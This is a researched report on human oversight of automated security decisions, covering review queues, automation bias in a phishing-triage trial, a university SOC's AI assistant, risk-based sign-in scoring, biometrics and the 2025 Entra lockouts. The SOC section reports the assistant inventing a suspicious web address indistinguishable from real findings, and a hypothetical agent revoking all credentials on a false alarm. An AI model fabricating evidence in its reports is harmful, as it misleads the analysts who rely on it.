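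A good drill records when the alarm went out, when someone opened it, when they reached the right diagnosis and when the machine was back online. If they spent eight of twelve minutes finding out who owns the server, adding the owner's name to the alarm will help more than hiring another analyst. The firm should also run some drills with the usual sign-in unavailable, because in Enriquez's experiment the automatic response locked out the administrators.

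### How many decisions a team can review

Reviewing 10,000 alerts a day at five minutes each takes about 833 hours, which is the work of 104 people on eight-hour shifts without breaks. Because alerts also arrive at weekends, a firm whose staff work five days a week would need about 146 people, before allowing for holidays. In Prophet Security's survey, the median was roughly 100 alerts a day, which would take one analyst a little over eight hours to review. A smaller firm can therefore have a person look at every alert, though not around the clock.

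Waiting time becomes a problem well before the team runs out of hours. Suppose one analyst handles approval requests that take five minutes each on average. In a standard queueing model with random arrivals and exponentially distributed review times, the average wait before a review starts is 5 × ρ/(1 − ρ) minutes, where ρ is the share of time the analyst is busy.

| Requests an hour | Share of time busy | Average wait before review starts |
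|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | Under 2 minutes |
| 6 | 50% | 5 minutes |
| 9 | 75% | 15 minutes |
| 11 | 92% | 55 minutes |

At 12 requests an hour, the queue grows without limit. Attacks tend to produce many requests at once, so waits will be longest when delay does the most harm. A firm that wants quick approvals has to keep its approvers idle about half the time, or give them other work that they can drop immediately. With one approver on duty around the clock at six requests an hour, the firm can handle 144 requests a day, about one in 70 of its 10,000 alerts.

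Firms therefore have to reserve human approval for a few decisions. Ghanem would not use it when there is too little time for a competent review. In those cases, the firm should either let the system act within preset limits or not automate the action.

### What Microsoft's trial found

Even a reviewer with enough time may defer to the machine. Automation bias can make people follow wrong advice (errors of commission) or miss problems that the machine did not flag (errors of omission). In a study of 40 clinicians reading knee scans, described in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the strength and persistence of the bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. Figures from medicine may therefore not apply to security.

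Security has a randomised trial of its own. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested a Microsoft product that sorts suspicious emails reported by staff. Bono works for Microsoft, so the company was testing its own product. The trial compared 167 outside security analysts in three groups, and each analyst judged 25 emails as malicious or not:

- The control group (52 analysts) saw the emails in random order, with no mention of AI.
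- A second group (56) saw the agent's verdict and a short explanation for each email, with those it had called malicious at the front of the queue.
- A third group (59) got the same order as the second, but without the verdicts or any hint that an agent had arranged it.

The emails came from a set of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported, 11 of which experts judged malicious. The agent had classified all 93 correctly, so Bono had to create mistakes to test the analysts. For a false "not malicious" verdict, he reversed the agent's verdict on a malicious email and replaced its explanation with one suited to a harmless email of the same kind. For instance, a fake Microsoft 365 message received the explanation written for a real one. He also checked that nothing in the explanation obviously contradicted the email.

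Each queue contained one malicious email wrongly cleared in this way and one harmless email wrongly called malicious. The other 23 verdicts were correct. Bono told the second group that about 80% of the agent's "malicious" verdicts and about 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct. Pay depended on speed and accuracy, and spotting a malicious email earned four times as many points as recognising a harmless one.

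Bono's headline estimate is that analysts with the agent would find 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group did. This assumes that the agent makes no mistakes, that about 12% of emails are malicious, and that analysts read only the emails the agent flags. No group worked this way. Bono calculated the figure from the second group's answers on flagged emails. With a less accurate agent and 20% malicious emails, the gain falls to 3.1 times. Depending on the scenario, 78% to 87% of the gain comes from skipping the emails the agent cleared, and the rest comes from seeing its verdicts and explanations.

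The trial also recorded how analysts judged each kind of email:

| Email and agent's verdict | Analysts' mistake | Verdict shown | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, wrongly cleared | Called it harmless | 46% | 17% |
| Harmless, wrongly flagged | Called it malicious | 54% | 48% |
| Malicious, correctly flagged | Called it harmless | 12% | 18% |
| Harmless, correctly cleared | Called it malicious | 14% | 35% |

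When the agent wrongly cleared a malicious email, analysts who saw its verdict missed the email 2.7 times as often as the control group (roughly 26 of 56 analysts, compared with 9 of 52). But analysts who saw the agent's verdicts also raised far fewer false alarms about harmless emails.

Bono concludes that analysts were not rubber-stamping "malicious" verdicts, since they did about as well on wrongly flagged emails as the control group did (the difference of six percentage points was not statistically significant). But analysts accepted more than half of the false alarms, so a firm that used such a review as its only check before deleting emails or suspending accounts would let most of the agent's mistaken actions through.

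The 46% figure has weaknesses too. Each analyst saw only one wrongly cleared email. It always came after the flagged ones, whereas the control group saw it at a random point, so tiredness may explain part of the gap. Comparing against the third group, which saw the emails in the same order but without the verdicts, could have settled this, but Bono compares mistakes only between the other two groups. The false verdicts may also be unrepresentative. A real agent is more likely to fail on difficult emails, which people would also find difficult, but Bono attached the false verdicts to emails the agent had judged correctly.

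### Whether people should check what the AI has cleared

Bono takes the 46% as a reason not to show analysts the cleared emails at all. He argues that analysts mostly agree with the agent, so their time is better spent on the flagged emails. The product already works this way by default.

Leaving cleared emails unreviewed saves a lot of time, but it lets through every wrongly cleared email. Analysts caught 54% of these even when they saw the false verdicts. The control group caught 83%, which suggests another remedy, blind review, in which analysts judge cleared emails without seeing the verdict.

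For a rough comparison based on the trial's figures, suppose staff report 1,000 emails, 200 of them malicious, and the agent has the 80% precision and 80% detection rate that Bono simulated. The agent would clear 800 emails, including 40 malicious ones. Analysts took about 1.8 minutes per harmless email with the agent's verdict and 2.4 minutes without it. Bono's table gives these times in seconds, but the numbers add up only if they are minutes.

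| Review of the 800 cleared emails | Malicious emails caught, of 40 | Harmless emails wrongly flagged | Analyst time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All, verdict shown | 22 | 106 | 24 hours |
| All, verdict hidden | 33 | 266 | 32 hours |
| Random 100, verdict hidden | 4 | 33 | 4 hours |

Reviewing everything blind catches the most attacks, but it takes almost a working week and produces eight false alarms for each attack it finds. A blind sample of 100 catches only four of the 40, and its main use is to estimate how many attacks the agent is missing. Four in a random 100 suggests about 32 in the 800, or nearly 40 after allowing for the 17% that reviewers miss. A firm that followed only Bono's advice would have no such estimate and would not notice if an attacker learned how to get emails cleared. But as with dismissed alerts, a small sample is little use if misses are much rarer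 than this.

An analyst has to sort the four real attacks from the 33 false alarms. One way to help is to show them the agent's explanation only after they record their own verdict, so that it can help them correct a false alarm without influencing their first judgement. Research cited in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) found that people rely less on wrong advice if they have to decide before seeing it. Explanations shown from the start can increase over-reliance, although they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is much easier than solving the problem alone. Bono did not test this sequence, and Ghanem lists its effect on security reviewers as an untested hypothesis.

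Blind review is also too slow for some decisions. An analyst who has five minutes to approve an isolation will want all the information the system has. For these decisions, the firm can plant a few requests it knows are wrong, as Ghanem suggests, and count how many the analyst refuses. Approving a planted request must not cause a real isolation. Ghanem cites experiments in which even experts stopped checking automation that was nearly always right, and started again when its reliability varied. Planted mistakes may therefore keep analysts alert as well as test them.

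### Fourteen months in a university SOC

The analysts in Microsoft's trial had not used the agent before and worked through one short queue. *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, a September 2026 field study by Banstola, Irving and colleagues, followed analysts who used an AI assistant on real cases for months. The study covers 14 months in the SOC of a large university, where two doctoral students worked as analysts and built the assistant around the job as they learned it. Other analysts used it for the last four months.

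The assistant gathers evidence about an alert from logs and reputation services, then drafts a report with a verdict and a recommended action. Its tools are read-only, so it can't isolate a machine, disable an account or close a case. A failed run wastes an investigation but changes nothing in the university's systems. *Governing AI-Assisted Security Operations* (De La Cruz, Sahay and Al Mamun, 2026) warns that even read-only searches can expose sensitive data, run up costs and mislead analysts, and recommends human approval for sensitive searches.

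Six analysts used the assistant on 108 cases. They kept some or all of its text in 98 (91%) of their final reports, but were much less willing to accept its judgement. Their verdict matched the assistant's in 72 cases (67%), and they deleted its recommended action in 34. In many of those cases, they kept nearly all of the evidence and deleted only the last few sentences.

Most disagreements came from alerts that the assistant labelled uncertain. There were 40 of these, and analysts closed 26 as benign. Fifteen of the 26 came from one rule, which detects a service that makes a private computer reachable from the internet. Using such a service would be suspicious in many offices, but the analysts knew that students routinely do it. The assistant had no tool for finding this out, and a firm could fix this by writing such local knowledge down.

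In seven cases the assistant classified an alert as malicious but the analyst classified it as benign. Banstola and colleagues consider only one of these a clear error by the assistant. In that case, the alert included a link to known malware as background reading, and the assistant reported the malware as if it had found it on the machine. The other six were judgement calls, four of them about traffic the firewall had already blocked.

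In the most worrying error, the assistant invented a suspicious web address. The address appeared neither in the alert nor in any search result, and nothing in the draft distinguished it from a real finding. The analyst discovered this only by asking where the address had come from. Two other errors, both invalid requests to a tool, were much less dangerous because they failed visibly.

Analysts' trust depended heavily on how easily they could check the evidence. At first the assistant reported its search results as text, and the analysts hardly used it because they would have had to repeat each search to check the results. The researchers then added screenshots of the original pages, captured by separate software that the language model could not alter. Use rose from 1.4% of the SOC's cases in the first four weeks to 47.9% in the last four. Other changes in that period, including a new report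 layout, may have contributed.

The three heaviest users estimated that the assistant saved them roughly 30% to 50% of their time. This is weak evidence, because nobody had timed the same work without the assistant.

Banstola and colleagues are somewhat reassured that analysts often edited the drafts and caught the invented address. But while analysts often lowered the assistant's verdict, they raised it in only two cases and never added an action it had not recommended. If the assistant wrongly called an attack benign and the analyst agreed, the study would count that as a match. Analysts in Microsoft's trial were especially likely to make this error, and to find it here, independent analysts would have had to redo some of the cases. By the end of the study, one analyst said they no longer worked cases without the assistant.

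The study covers one university, whose experienced analysts chose which cases to give the assistant. It also provides little evidence about agents that can act. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on agents that help run networks and computer systems, found fairly strong evidence for read-only assistance but much less for agents that make changes. Once an agent has isolated a server, an analyst can no longer prevent the action by striking out a recommendation and can only limit the damage.

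### Approval, veto, dual approval and sampling

A system that requires approval acts only after someone says yes. A system with a veto window announces an action and carries it out after a set time unless someone says no. The two differ most when nobody answers, because the action then goes ahead only under the veto window.

A firm can use the cost formula from the last section to decide what happens if a reviewer doesn't respond. The action should go ahead if the probability of an attack is above the threshold for acting, and otherwise be held back. For the payment server with the 17% threshold, the firm should let the action go ahead at a probability of 30% and hold it back at 10%.

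A veto window also gives the intruder extra time. Under the exponential model of breakout times, about 29% of the intruders who spread do so within ten minutes. If staff can quickly reverse the action, it is usually better to act at once and let them undo it. Veto windows make more sense when the action is hard to reverse, an attack is fairly likely and somebody is watching. With the night-time P_int of 55% from the drills above, 45% of mistaken actions would go ahead even if every analyst who responded in time judged correctly.

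Dual approval requires two people, so it is slower than single approval and fails more often because someone doesn't respond in time. If each approver independently has a 95% chance of responding in time, both will do so about 90% of the time. If each has a 55% chance, both will do so about 30% of the time.

A second approver also catches fewer extra mistakes than if the two approvers made their mistakes independently, because some cases fool almost everyone. In Microsoft's trial, analysts accepted 54% of false alarms. If two analysts made their mistakes independently, both would accept only 29%. Suppose instead that half of the false alarms are easy and fool each analyst 10% of the time, while the other half are hard and fool each analyst 98% of the time. Each analyst still accepts 54% on average, but both accept about 49%. Ghanem uses a general version of this result, in which the probability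 that two checks both fail is the product of their average failure rates plus the covariance between them. The covariance is large when both checks tend to fail on the same cases.

The risk of a mistaken approval grows if the second approver can see that the first has already approved. Each may also assume that the other has checked, a risk Gaube and colleagues identified when they applied their framework to a hiring system with two overseers. The approvers should therefore record their decisions separately and, if possible, know different things.

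A hypothetical case from Kang and colleagues shows why approvers should have different knowledge. Maintenance leaves a firm's clocks slightly out of step, so the one-time codes that staff use to sign in stop working. An agent mistakes the failed sign-ins for an attack and revokes everyone's credentials, and no one finds out until afterwards. Kang and colleagues would by default bar the agent from doing this on its own, and would require approval from both a SOC supervisor and the person who runs the identity system. A second SOC analyst might have made the same mistake as the agent, but the person who runs the identity system would probably have known about the maintenance.

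Sampled review happens after the system has acted, so it can't stop a particular mistake, but it works well against faults that repeat. If a fault affects 2% of actions, a random sample of 150 has a 95% chance of including at least one case, though the reviewer still has to recognise it. Reviewers can also spend 20 minutes on each case instead of five. Ghanem expects that, when there are many actions, sampling a system with tight limits will catch more errors than requiring approval for every action, because people stop paying attention to long queues of requests. Nobody has tested this directly, and sampling will almost certainly miss a disaster that happens once in 10,000 actions.

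| Arrangement | If nobody responds | Main weakness | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | The system does nothing | Attacks spread during the wait | Costly actions when an attack is unlikely |
| Veto window | The system acts | Mistakes go ahead if nobody is watching | Actions that are hard to reverse when an attack is likely |
| Dual approval | The system does nothing | Slowest, and both people may make the same mistake | Actions that affect the whole firm |
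| Sampled review | The system has already acted | Cannot prevent a single mistake | Frequent, reversible actions |

In July 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate recommended human approval for high-impact or sensitive actions by AI agents (ASD 2026). The six cyber agencies take the same position, according to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*. Requiring approval is sensible where people answer in time. The clerk's employer probably has nobody on duty at three in the morning, so if isolating the production server requires approval, the server will stay connected until somebody wakes up. The firm can pay for an on-call service and test it with drills at that hour, or it can decide that an intruder on the server overnight would do less harm than a mistaken shutdown.

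## Controlling who gets in without locking out the wrong people

An identity service that handles 100,000 sign-ins a day can't have an analyst approve each one. But unlike a system that isolates servers, it can require more proof from the user. If it wrongly flags an honest user, this step-up check delays them by only half a minute, unless they can't supply the proof.

### How a sign-in gets its score

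Once someone enters the right password, the service records the time, the browser and type of device, and the network address, which indicates a rough location and the internet provider. It compares these signals with the user's own history and with everyone else's sign-ins. Including other users prevents some needless alarms, because a browser version that is new for one user means little in a week when half of all users have updated.

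Freeman, Jain and colleagues (2016), in *Who Are You?*, published the first public evaluation of this kind of scoring, using data from LinkedIn. Their score is a likelihood ratio. It divides the probability of seeing this sign-in from an attacker by the probability of seeing it from a legitimate user:

g_u(x) = p(x, u | A) / p(x, u | L)

Here u is the account, x is the set of signals, A means an attack and L a legitimate sign-in. Few services have enough confirmed attacks to estimate the top half directly. Freeman and colleagues therefore assume that the signals are independent of each other, and that an attacker's signals don't depend on whose account he is attacking. Leaving out a constant, the ratio becomes

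g_u(x) = ∏ₖ [ p(A | xₖ) × p(xₖ) / p(xₖ | u, L) ] × p(u | A) / p(u | L)

For each signal k, p(xₖ) is the share of all sign-ins that have the value xₖ, and p(xₖ | u, L) is the share of this user's sign-ins that have it. p(A | xₖ) is a reputation score, which is high for a network address with a record of abuse. The final fraction compares how often attackers target the account with how often its owner uses it.

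The table applies the middle part of the formula to the accounts clerk, with invented figures.

| Signal | Usual laptop at home | New laptop abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Country: everyone's share ÷ hers | 90% ÷ 99% = 0.9 | 1% ÷ 0.1% = 10 |
| Browser: everyone's share ÷ hers | 5% ÷ 95% = 0.05 | 5% ÷ 1% = 5 |
| Product | About 0.05 | 50 |

The trip raises her score about a thousandfold, even if the foreign address has a clean reputation. The service then allows the sign-in if the score is below a lower threshold, refuses it if the score is above an upper one, and requires a step-up check if the score is in between.

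If the clerk has never signed in from abroad, her share for that country is zero, and the formula would divide by zero. Freeman and colleagues avoid this by reserving some probability for values the service has not yet seen. They reserve more for a new address at a familiar provider than for a new country. With a setting that barely penalised a new country, the chance that an attack outscored a legitimate sign-in fell from about 0.95 to 0.82.

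The final fraction disadvantages people who rarely sign in. If attackers target all accounts equally, someone who signs in once a month scores about 20 times as high as someone who signs in every working day, on otherwise identical evidence. The difference is statistically sound, because attacks make up a larger share of the sign-ins to a rarely used account. But it also means that the service most often asks for extra proof from infrequent users, who have the least practice in giving it.

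### What tests on real sign-ins found

Freeman and colleagues built their model on six months of LinkedIn history and tested it on the following six months. With the threshold set to challenge 10% of legitimate sign-ins, it caught 95% of the attempts in one attack by a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and 77% of the sign-ins to accounts that LinkedIn's security team knew had been compromised. A much simpler rule, challenging any sign-in from a new country, caught 99% of the botnet's attempts and challenged only 3.7% of legitimate users, but it caught less than 7% of the compromised accounts. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the simple rule, because LinkedIn's defences already included it and the compromised accounts were the ones that had got past those defences.

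The assumption that an attacker's signals don't depend on the victim is false when the attacker copies the victim's browser and uses an IP address in the same country. In a simulation of this attack, the model caught 74% of attempts with reputation scores and 19% without them.

*Pump Up Password Security!* (Wiefling, Jørgensen and colleagues, 2022) reports a much larger test of a version of the same formula, using data on 3.3 million customers of the Norwegian telecoms company Telenor and 31.3 million sign-in attempts. The test measured how often the service would have to challenge honest customers to stop a given share of attackers who already had the password. The table gives the result for a typical customer with 12 past sign-ins.

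| Attackers stopped | Checks needed against attackers signing in from random countries | Checks needed against attackers copying the victim's country and browser |
|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | Every 4 sign-ins | Every 2.4 sign-ins |
| 99% | Every 6 | Every 4 |
| 98% | Every 12 | Every 6 |
| 90% | None | Every 12 |

About 97% of the identified attacks came from a different country than the victim, so even a lenient setting stops most of them. The 87 real account takeovers were the hardest to stop. Stopping 78% of them required checking the typical customer once every six sign-ins, and stopping 90% required a check at every sign-in. These two figures are rough because there were so few cases.

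The average Telenor customer had signed in only about four times, and customers with less history faced more checks. When the researchers set the system to stop 99% of attackers operating from the victim's own country, daily users had to give extra proof of identity at about every fourth sign-in, and people who signed in weekly or less often had to give it almost every time. The researchers warn that someone who meets an unexpected check after several months may be unable to pass it.

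*What's in Score for Website Users* (Wiefling, Dürmuth and Lo Iacono, 2021), an earlier study of 780 users, found that small changes to the settings can have large effects. In the Telenor data, a simpler model that only looked for exact matches with the user's history stopped 96% of attackers who disguised their country, but a tiny change in its threshold reduced that to 53%. Outsiders find it hard to check how well a service has chosen its settings, because few services publish how their systems work. For *Evaluation of Real-World Risk-Based Authentication at Online Services Revisited*, Makowski and Pöhn (2023) had to probe Google, Amazon and Facebook with test accounts, and several of their test cases rarely triggered a check.

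### Who gets locked out

Suppose a service handles 100,000 legitimate sign-ins a day and wrongly challenges 0.5% of them, or 500. If 4% of the people challenged can't pass, the service locks out 20 people a day. In the table, the 4% stays fixed and the share of sign-ins challenged varies.

| Legitimate sign-ins challenged | Extra checks a day | People locked out a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 500 | 20 |
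| 10%, as in the LinkedIn test | 10,000 | 400 |
| 25%, or every fourth sign-in | 25,000 | 1,000 |

A 99.98% success rate for legitimate sign-ins looks excellent in a monthly report. If 50,000 employees each sign in twice a day, that rate still means 20 failed sign-ins a day. Each employee would be locked out about once in seven years if the failures were spread evenly, but about every 25 days if the same 500 people had all of them. A firm therefore needs to know which employees are being locked out.

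Sign-in checks can lock out legitimate users who travel, or whose software makes them appear to. Besides comparing countries, many services use an "impossible travel" rule, which *Trackly* (2026) describes. It divides the distance between two consecutive sign-ins by the time between them and flags any speed above about 1,000 km/h. An employee who flies from London to New York stays under this limit, though the new country still raises her risk score. The rule is more likely to flag a colleague in London whose company software routes his traffic through New York. If he signs in both directly and through that software within ten minutes, he appears to have travelled at more than 30,000 km/h. The traveller may instead be locked out because her sign-in code goes to a phone that doesn't work abroad.

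Shared devices make it easier to let in an impostor and to lock out a legitimate user by mistake. If 30 factory workers use one terminal, they all have the same address and browser, so those signals can't distinguish a worker from a colleague who has watched her type her password. If a thief misuses one account from that terminal, the address gets a worse reputation and the other 29 workers' risk scores go up.

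Disabled users may have an ordinary score and still fail the check. A code can expire before someone using a screen reader finds and enters it, and a face check may require a movement the user can't make. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) recommend tracking failed authentications, account recovery attempts and how long the help desk takes to resolve problems. They suggest comparing these figures between groups by age, sex or region, preferably without collecting more personal data. Those categories won't reveal a problem with screen readers, so a firm should also have disabled staff try the check before it goes live.

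*Towards a Risk-Cost Model for Financial Adaptive Authentication* (2026) criticizes many proposals for concentrating on detection accuracy and giving little attention to the burden that challenges place on users. The cost formula for automated responses applies here too, but C, the cost of a mistake, varies between people. A mistaken challenge takes half a minute for an employee with a phone on her desk, but it could cost an employee who can't receive the code a day's pay.

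### Faces, voices and synthetic media

A face or fingerprint can replace a typed code, but biometric matching has two error rates of its own. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the system accepts. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between two samples from the same person that it rejects. A false match lets an impostor in, so this report counts it as a false negative, although biometrics researchers call it a false positive.

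NIST requires a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 or better in every demographic group and recommends a false non-match rate below 5%. At 5%, a firm whose 10,000 employees sign in by face each morning would wrongly reject 500 of them on the first try. A second try helps if a blurred picture caused the failure, but much less if the cause was a facial injury.

A low overall false match rate can hide large differences between groups. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, presented NIST's results for one algorithm, with a single threshold set to give about 3 false matches per 100,000 comparisons overall. Among men aged 20 to 35 born in the same country, the algorithm made a false match about once in 24,000 comparisons for Poland, once in 1,600 for Vietnam and once in 1,550 for Ghana. The rate for Ghana is about 15 times the rate for Poland and more than six times NIST's limit. Other algorithms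 may do better or worse. False matches between people of similar background matter because a colleague or relative who tries to use someone's account often comes from the same background.

A firm could raise the threshold until the worst-served group meets the limit. NIST considers it infeasible to set a different threshold for each group, so the higher threshold would apply to everyone, and more genuine users would fail the check.

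The two kinds of error also have different causes. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* reports that false match rates differ between groups even when the photographs are excellent, and one possible reason is that the training data included too few people from some groups. False non-matches depend strongly on image quality. Poor lighting can underexpose dark skin, and a badly adjusted camera can catch very tall or short people at the wrong angle. Anyone investigating why some employees can't get in should check the camera before replacing the algorithm.

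Sign-in compares one face with one stored template. Searching for a face in a long list is riskier, and the EU's AI Act also distinguishes between the two. With a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 and a list of 1,000 people, roughly one innocent visitor in ten would match somebody on the list if the comparisons were independent. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used this kind of search to spot suspected shoplifters. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* recounts that staff confronted customers and sometimes banned them because of bad matches. US regulators barred the company from using the technology in its stores for five years, noting more false matches in stores that served mainly Black and Asian communities.

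NIST's false match rate covers only impostors who present their own faces. An attacker can instead hold a photograph or mask up to the camera, or bypass the camera by feeding synthetic video straight into the software. Grother points out that faces are easy to steal because social media and company websites are full of them. NIST requires face systems to check for fakes held up to the camera and recommends that fewer than 7% of such attempts succeed. But if each attempt had a 7% chance of success and the attempts were independent, at least one in a series of ten would succeed about half the time, and NIST allows up to ten failures in a row before the system has to impose a delay.

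For this reason, among others, NIST allows biometrics only in combination with a physical device the user holds, so a thief with a perfect fake face would still need the clerk's phone or security key. NIST also requires that users have a non-biometric alternative. A system can guard against injected video by verifying that the images come from a camera it knows. The Kantara Initiative, which certifies identity services against NIST's guidelines, has added criteria for detecting injection, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*.

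NIST bans voice comparison for authentication. A firm that follows this rule at sign-in can still break it at the help desk if staff reset passwords for anyone who sounds like the account holder.

### What NIST requires where AI is used

NIST wrote the guidelines for US federal agencies, but other organisations can adopt them. NIST mainly requires disclosure for AI used in any part of an identity system. A supplier must tell the organisations that rely on it where it uses AI, how it trained its models and on what data, how often it updates them, and the results of all its tests. Organisations that use AI must also assess the privacy risks, and NIST recommends that they follow its general framework for managing AI risk.

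These rules would give the clerk's employer much better information than most buyers get. But they don't limit how many honest users a risk score may challenge, so the employer must set its own limit. NIST treats risk scoring as a supplemental control, and an organisation that adds one must assess and document its effects.

The rules on redress are more helpful to someone who has lost access. Organisations need a complaints process that people can easily find, use and track, and staff who review the evidence impartially. If an algorithm helps decide complaints, people must be available to overrule it. Biometric Update's *ATARC publishes implementation guide for NIST SP 800-63-4* lists formal redress and AI governance among the new operational requirements, so many organisations are probably still setting them up.

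### The Microsoft Entra lockouts of April 2025

On the Saturday of Easter weekend in 2025, administrators at many organisations found that Microsoft's identity service had marked some of their users as high risk and blocked them. The stated reason was leaked credentials, but the evidence didn't fit. One administrator, quoted in TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts* (2025), had about half a dozen blocked accounts with little in common. All used multi-factor authentication, and none showed a risky sign-in or any other warning. Petri's *Microsoft Entra ID MACE Credential Revocation Tool Triggers Mass Account Lockouts* (2025) adds that the system also blocked people who didn't use passwords, which made a leaked password an unlikely explanation.

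Administrators first suspected a new application called MACE Credential Revocation, which had appeared in their systems just before the alerts. They thought Microsoft had switched on a faulty new detector for leaked credentials. Office 365 for IT Pros' *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (2025) includes an audit log that supports part of this theory. The log shows that the application appeared at 05:00:42 on 19 April and changed the author's account at 05:01, forcing him to sign in again.

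Microsoft's support team gave a different explanation. On Friday 18 April, the company discovered that it had been logging some users' refresh tokens by mistake. A refresh token lets a program stay signed in without asking for the password again. Microsoft normally logs only information about these tokens, because anyone who obtained a token might be able to use it. It corrected the logging and invalidated the tokens as a precaution, but in doing so accidentally generated alerts that the users' credentials might have leaked. Microsoft said it had no sign that anyone had misused the tokens.

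The alerts locked users out because they raised those users' risk level to high, and many organisations had policies that automatically blocked high-risk users. Without those policies, the alerts would only have been a nuisance. Each automated step worked as configured, and nobody had a chance to notice that the first alert was false before the block took effect.

The two explanations are partly compatible. The timing suggests that the new application invalidated the tokens, so administrators were probably right that it was involved. But Microsoft's statement attributes the alerts to the clean-up of the tokens, not to a detector that misread stolen data. Petri reports that Microsoft blamed the application, but the statement it quotes doesn't mention the application. The statement also dates the alerts to 20 April, a day later than the audit log does.

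A Microsoft spokesperson later confirmed to TechRadar that the company had "inadvertently generated security alerts" and said it had notified all affected customers. But on the day of the incident, Microsoft's service status page showed no problem with Entra, and support told one customer that a regional outage was the cause, though Microsoft had reported none.

Blocked users could regain access by resetting their passwords. Administrators could also mark users as safe, and Petri advises checking when each user's risk level last changed, to clear only the accounts this incident affected. Clearing every high-risk user that morning might have let a real thief back in.

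### Designing for mistakes

The Entra policies would have done much less harm if they had let users prove their identity before refusing them access. A high score should normally lead to a stronger check, and the service should refuse only users who fail it or accounts that the firm knows a thief controls. The check also has to resist phishing. The thief in the opening example got the code from the clerk's phone by asking her for it on a fake page. A security key that works only with the genuine site would have stopped him, because the fake page could not have used the key's response.

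A system can also grant partial access. *Adaptive Authorization as a Second Line of Defense* (2026) proposes restricting what a user may do after a risky sign-in, weighing the remaining risk against the functions the user loses. The clerk signing in from abroad on her new laptop might be able to read and answer mail but not create mail rules or change a supplier's bank details. She could still do most of her day's work, while a thief using her account could not take the two most useful steps in the fraud.

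A firm should have at least two emergency administrator accounts that are exempt from blocking by risk score as well as from automatic containment. In the Entra incident, the invalidated tokens only forced people to sign in again. The risk policy then blocked them, so an exempt administrator could probably have signed in and paused it. Exemption from the risk score doesn't justify weaker proof of identity, so each account should need its own security key, and the keys should be kept in different places. Staff should also use the accounts in a drill after every major policy change, to check that nobody has removed the exemptions by accident.

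Ordinary users need a recovery route that doesn't depend on the blocked account. A reset link is useless if it goes to a mailbox the user can't open, and so is a help desk that takes requests only from signed-in employees. A firm could print a phone number on staff badges and let employees prove who they are in person, or through a manager who calls them on a number the firm had on file before the lockout.

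Thieves will also try to use the redress process, and NIST requires organisations to protect it against identity fraud. The help desk should therefore not rely on a phone number added that morning, and a recovered account could have restricted permissions for its first day. Attackers can also deliberately lock users out by entering wrong passwords. NIST caps consecutive failures at 100 and suggests increasing the wait between attempts, from 30 seconds up to an hour, so that a guesser is slowed long before the real user loses access.

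Lockouts need an hourly cap, like the one on isolating laptops. The 20 lockouts a day in the worked example would average two an hour over a ten-hour working day. If lockouts were independent, ten in one hour would happen by chance only about once in nine years. Real lockouts cluster, for instance on the first morning after a holiday or when a phone network fails, but the firm would want to know about those surges too. When lockouts reach ten in an hour, the service should stop refusing people, switch to strong checks with restricted permissions, and call someone. It shouldn't let everyone in, because a mass theft of passwords would also produce a burst of high scores.

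The cap also needs a reliable count. Microsoft offers a report of sign-ins blocked by policy, but according to Office 365 for IT Pros, it showed none when checked after the April lockout. A firm should block a test account and check that the number goes up before relying on the report.

### How much to watch staff

Better knowledge of a user's habits can reduce both kinds of error, so there is always a security argument for recording more. When security teams apply anomaly detection to employees' activity, they call it user and entity behaviour analytics. It can reveal a slow attack that stays below the limits of fixed rules. *Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data* (2026) presents such a method for sign-ins as a reference design and doesn't claim to show that it works. Other systems keep checking users throughout the session, using signals such as typing rhythm.

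This data can reveal a lot about employees. A sign-in history shows where people were and when they worked, and a sudden change in someone's typing may reflect an injury they haven't mentioned to their employer. NIST counts keystroke patterns, mouse movements and gait as biometrics, and requires organisations that use biometrics to authenticate people to offer a non-biometric alternative.

The research suggests that a firm can collect much less data than it might think. The LinkedIn model used only the network address and browser. In the Norwegian study, Wiefling and colleagues concluded that eight past sign-ins per user were enough to stop 99.5% of attackers who copied the victim's country and browser, while challenging the typical user less than half the time. That is still a lot of challenges, but the method doesn't require years of records. Telenor scrambled the network addresses before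 giving the researchers the data, and this didn't affect the scores. Wiefling, Tolsdorf and Lo Iacono (2023), in *Privacy Considerations for Risk-Based Authentication Systems*, tested similar protections on data from 780 users and found that services could increase privacy.

Some signals are of little use. In a rough check of the LinkedIn data, Freeman and colleagues found that the time between sign-ins followed very similar patterns for attackers and real users. Timing may be more useful to an employer, because office hours are more regular than visits to LinkedIn. Before an employer starts keeping a signal, it should show on its own data that the signal improves detection.

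The firm should also set a deletion date for sign-in records and tell staff what it collects. Only the people who investigate security incidents should have access to the records. If line managers can look up when the clerk signs in each morning, they can use the records to monitor working hours, and staff who realise this have a reason to avoid the security checks.

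## Blocking fraud while protecting genuine customers

A thief who gets past an employer's sign-in checks still needs a bank to send the money. Like the employer, the bank can err by letting a thief through or by blocking a genuine customer. The two errors cost different people money, so choosing a threshold for blocking payments partly means deciding how much weight to give each group's losses.

### From a score to a closed account

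Suppose the accounts clerk sends a £2,000 deposit from her own bank account to a roofer she has never paid before. The bank's fraud model uses the amount, her history, her device, how recently she added the payee, other customers' payments and what the bank knows about the roofer's account. It gives the payment a 4% chance of being fraud. A separate check, which UK banks call Confirmation of Payee, compares the name she typed with the name on the roofer's account.

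Before deciding whether to release, hold or refuse a payment, the bank can require an extra identity check, known as a step-up check. This works well against a thief who has taken over a customer's account, because he may not have her phone or security key. It does little against an authorised push payment (APP) scam, in which a criminal tricks the customer into sending the money herself, because she can pass every identity check. The bank can ask what the payment is for, but a competent scammer will have told her what to answer.

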